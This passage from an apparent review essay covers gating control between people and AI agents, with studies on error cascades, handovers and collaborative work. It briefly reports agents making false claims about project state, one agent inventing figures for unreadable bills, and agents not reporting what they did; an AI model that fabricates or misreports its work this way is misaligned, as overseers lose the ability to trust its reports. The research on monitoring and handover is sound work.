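A gate can instead count the agent's mistakes. Yan and colleagues assume that errors come in runs, because an agent reuses its own earlier output. If it misreads a failing test, it may edit the wrong file, and the result can then mislead the agent in its next diagnosis.

A state error is a false claim about the project, and an action error is an attempt at something the agent can't do or isn't allowed to do. In one recorded session, a coding agent made both. It made an action error when it tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it made a state error when it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained that step.

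Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier errors help predict later ones, using 163 logged sessions from five software projects. They fitted two models to some of the sessions and tested both on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. Both models used information about the project and the time since the session began, but only one also used the history of errors.

A model scored higher if it predicted a high rate of errors when one occurred, and lower if it predicted high rates at other times. Using the history raised the score by 10.0 on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. Averaged over the 52 errors, each was about 21% more likely under the model with history. History also improved predictions in a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions, 270 of which were failures.

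This is moderate evidence that past errors are a useful warning of later ones, but weak evidence that one error causes the next. Some sessions are harder than others, and a hard session would produce errors throughout even if no error led to another. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had selected the sessions, their error labels were provisional, and they had tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set.

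They then built a simulation around a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

$$\lambda_i(t)=\mu_i+(1-e)\sum_{k:\,t_k<t}\phi_{i j_k}(t-t_k) .$$

Here $\lambda_i(t)$ is the expected rate of errors of type $i$ at time $t$, and $\mu_i$ is the rate with no earlier errors. The sum runs over all earlier errors, where error $k$ was of type $j_k$ and happened at time $t_k$. The function $\phi$ gives the amount each one still adds, which shrinks over time. Checking effort $e$ runs from 0 to 1 and reduces the influence of past errors.

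Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent normally makes 0.5 errors per hour. Each error raises the rate by 2 per hour, and this increase halves every ten minutes. If the agent made errors 10 and 20 minutes ago, the current rate is $0.5+1+0.5=2$ per hour, four times the normal rate. Checking with $e=0.5$ lowers it to 1.25. After another hour without errors, the rate is almost back to 0.5, and the agent can safely have control again. A gate based only on the current state of the project would not detect this temporary rise in risk.

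In the simulation, a learned gate decides how urgently to switch between an autonomous agent and a person who directs the work with AI help. It also decides how much the person checks. The score combines the quality of the project with the costs of instability, labour, checking and handovers. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Who has control | Agent starts | Person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that uses the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
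| Gate without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |

In the simulation, the gate with error timing showed synergy by beating both fixed arrangements. Without error timing, it did worse than leaving the person in control throughout. The result also depended on the learning method. Only one of the eight learned versions, the one in the first row, beat the person when the person started.

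The gate sensibly gave the person more control when errors triggered more errors. When the agent started, the person had control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered few others, 46.4% at the standard setting, and 73.6% if they triggered many. Raising the penalty for using the person's time reduced their share of control.

No real person took over from an agent in any of these tests. The simulation assumes that human checking works and that the person works at full ability as soon as they take over, so it leaves out the time needed to read a long history. It also assumes that the gate registers every error immediately. But the agent that invented figures for the unreadable bills would not have triggered a warning until someone compared the figures with the originals. Like the progress gate for robots, this gate can respond only to detected failures.

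### Dividing real tasks between people and agents

Wang and colleagues give a small example of a handover in which a person and an agent did better together than either did alone. The agent, Manus, failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the right files. When a person found and collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

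The agent still couldn't get past the missing files when it was given a written description of how people did the same task, so in this case advice couldn't replace a turn by the person. But this was a demonstration, and Wang and colleagues placed the handover where they already knew the agent would fail. In ordinary use, a gate would have to detect the failure point as the task unfolds.

In the wider comparison, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, but agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed, which makes such a division attractive. Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on looking closely at something. They recommend handing over whole steps, not single clicks or keystrokes.

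The people in the study could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those without it, although some of this help was only advice, such as ideas for a logo. Having AI do the whole task made people 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the result.

The evidence for the slowdown comes from only about three of the 48 sessions, based on the paper's percentages. In those sessions, people used AI for the whole task. People also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who handed over the whole task tended to have less expertise.

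Some invented numbers show how checking can cancel an agent's speed. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a task. An agent takes 10 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time, and the person then checks the result and starts again if it is wrong. With $c$ minutes of checking, the average time is

$$10+c+0.3\times 60 = 28+c .$$

If checking takes 15 minutes, the pair needs 43 minutes on average. If it takes 40 minutes, the pair needs 68, and the person would have been faster alone. The pair saves time only when checking takes less than 32 minutes. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, that limit rises to 44 minutes, provided that the person's checks catch every failure.

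### Strict turns or free access

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, tested a looser arrangement in which a person and an agent share an editor or a notebook and either can act at any time. Whenever something changes, the agent chooses whether to act, send a message or wait. In the main study, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 150 sessions. Users compared the results with what the agent produced alone from the initial request:

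| Task | Team's result preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Writing about related research | 66% | 53% to 79% |

This is good evidence that people improved on the agent's work. They did so partly because they knew what they wanted from the trip or the text, while the agent alone had only the request. The study had no human-only arm, so it can't show synergy. The missing arm matters because, in the pooled results for generative AI, teams usually beat the person but fell short of the better member working alone.

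Working together also had drawbacks. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as agents that didn't report what they had done. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring earlier feedback and repeating the same failed step.

These problems sometimes kept teams with simulated users from finishing within the 30-step limit. GPT-4o delivered a travel plan in 87% of runs alone and 74% with a simulated partner. The teams' delivered plans scored higher, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.59 for the agent alone. But if a missing plan counts as zero, the team's average is 0.49, slightly below the agent's 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team still scores higher when missing plans count as zero, at 0.64 compared with 0.57. Teams with real users always produced a result.

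A smaller experiment compared free access with strict alternation, in which the person and the agent took turns action by action and the screen blocked the person during the agent's turn. Professional travel planners and data analysts tried both versions. In each of the two tasks, they preferred free access in 14 of 20 comparisons. That result could be chance in either task alone, but the agreement between the tasks makes chance less likely. In travel planning, satisfaction was also significantly higher with free access (3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.55), though the quality of the plans hardly differed.

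The result counts only against forced turns, not against alternating control in general. On the robot arm with the gamepad, the person could take over at any moment, which the strict version prevented. With a document, a person can also correct one paragraph while the agent drafts another, whereas two parties can't steer one arm that way.

### How often people step in

In the main Collaborative Gym study, 21% to 32% of users' actions were direct changes to the shared work, and the others were mostly messages to the agent. The share of direct changes was highest for writing about related research, where users often had firm views and gave step-by-step instructions. Users were also least satisfied with that task. People therefore use direct control when they have it, but a direct edit isn't always a takeover, because the agent could keep working at the same time.

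We can learn even less about takeovers from Anthropic's figures on turn length, because a turn can end when the agent finishes, when it has a question, or when the user loses patience. A low interruption rate would also be hard to interpret without checking the work, since it could mean that the agent rarely went wrong or that nobody was watching.

Studies of developers have similar problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed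 who joined. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

Handover changes when a person runs several agents, because the person switches between several unfinished tasks, each with its own history, instead of alternating control with one agent. While the person reads one agent's work, the others may be waiting or making mistakes.

Researchers can get around the missing volunteers by giving everyone an agent and varying which one they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The experimenters randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Teams with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what teams with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better agent made the team much better, but comparing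 the two teams can't show whether either outperformed its own agent working alone. Outperforming the agent becomes harder as agents improve.
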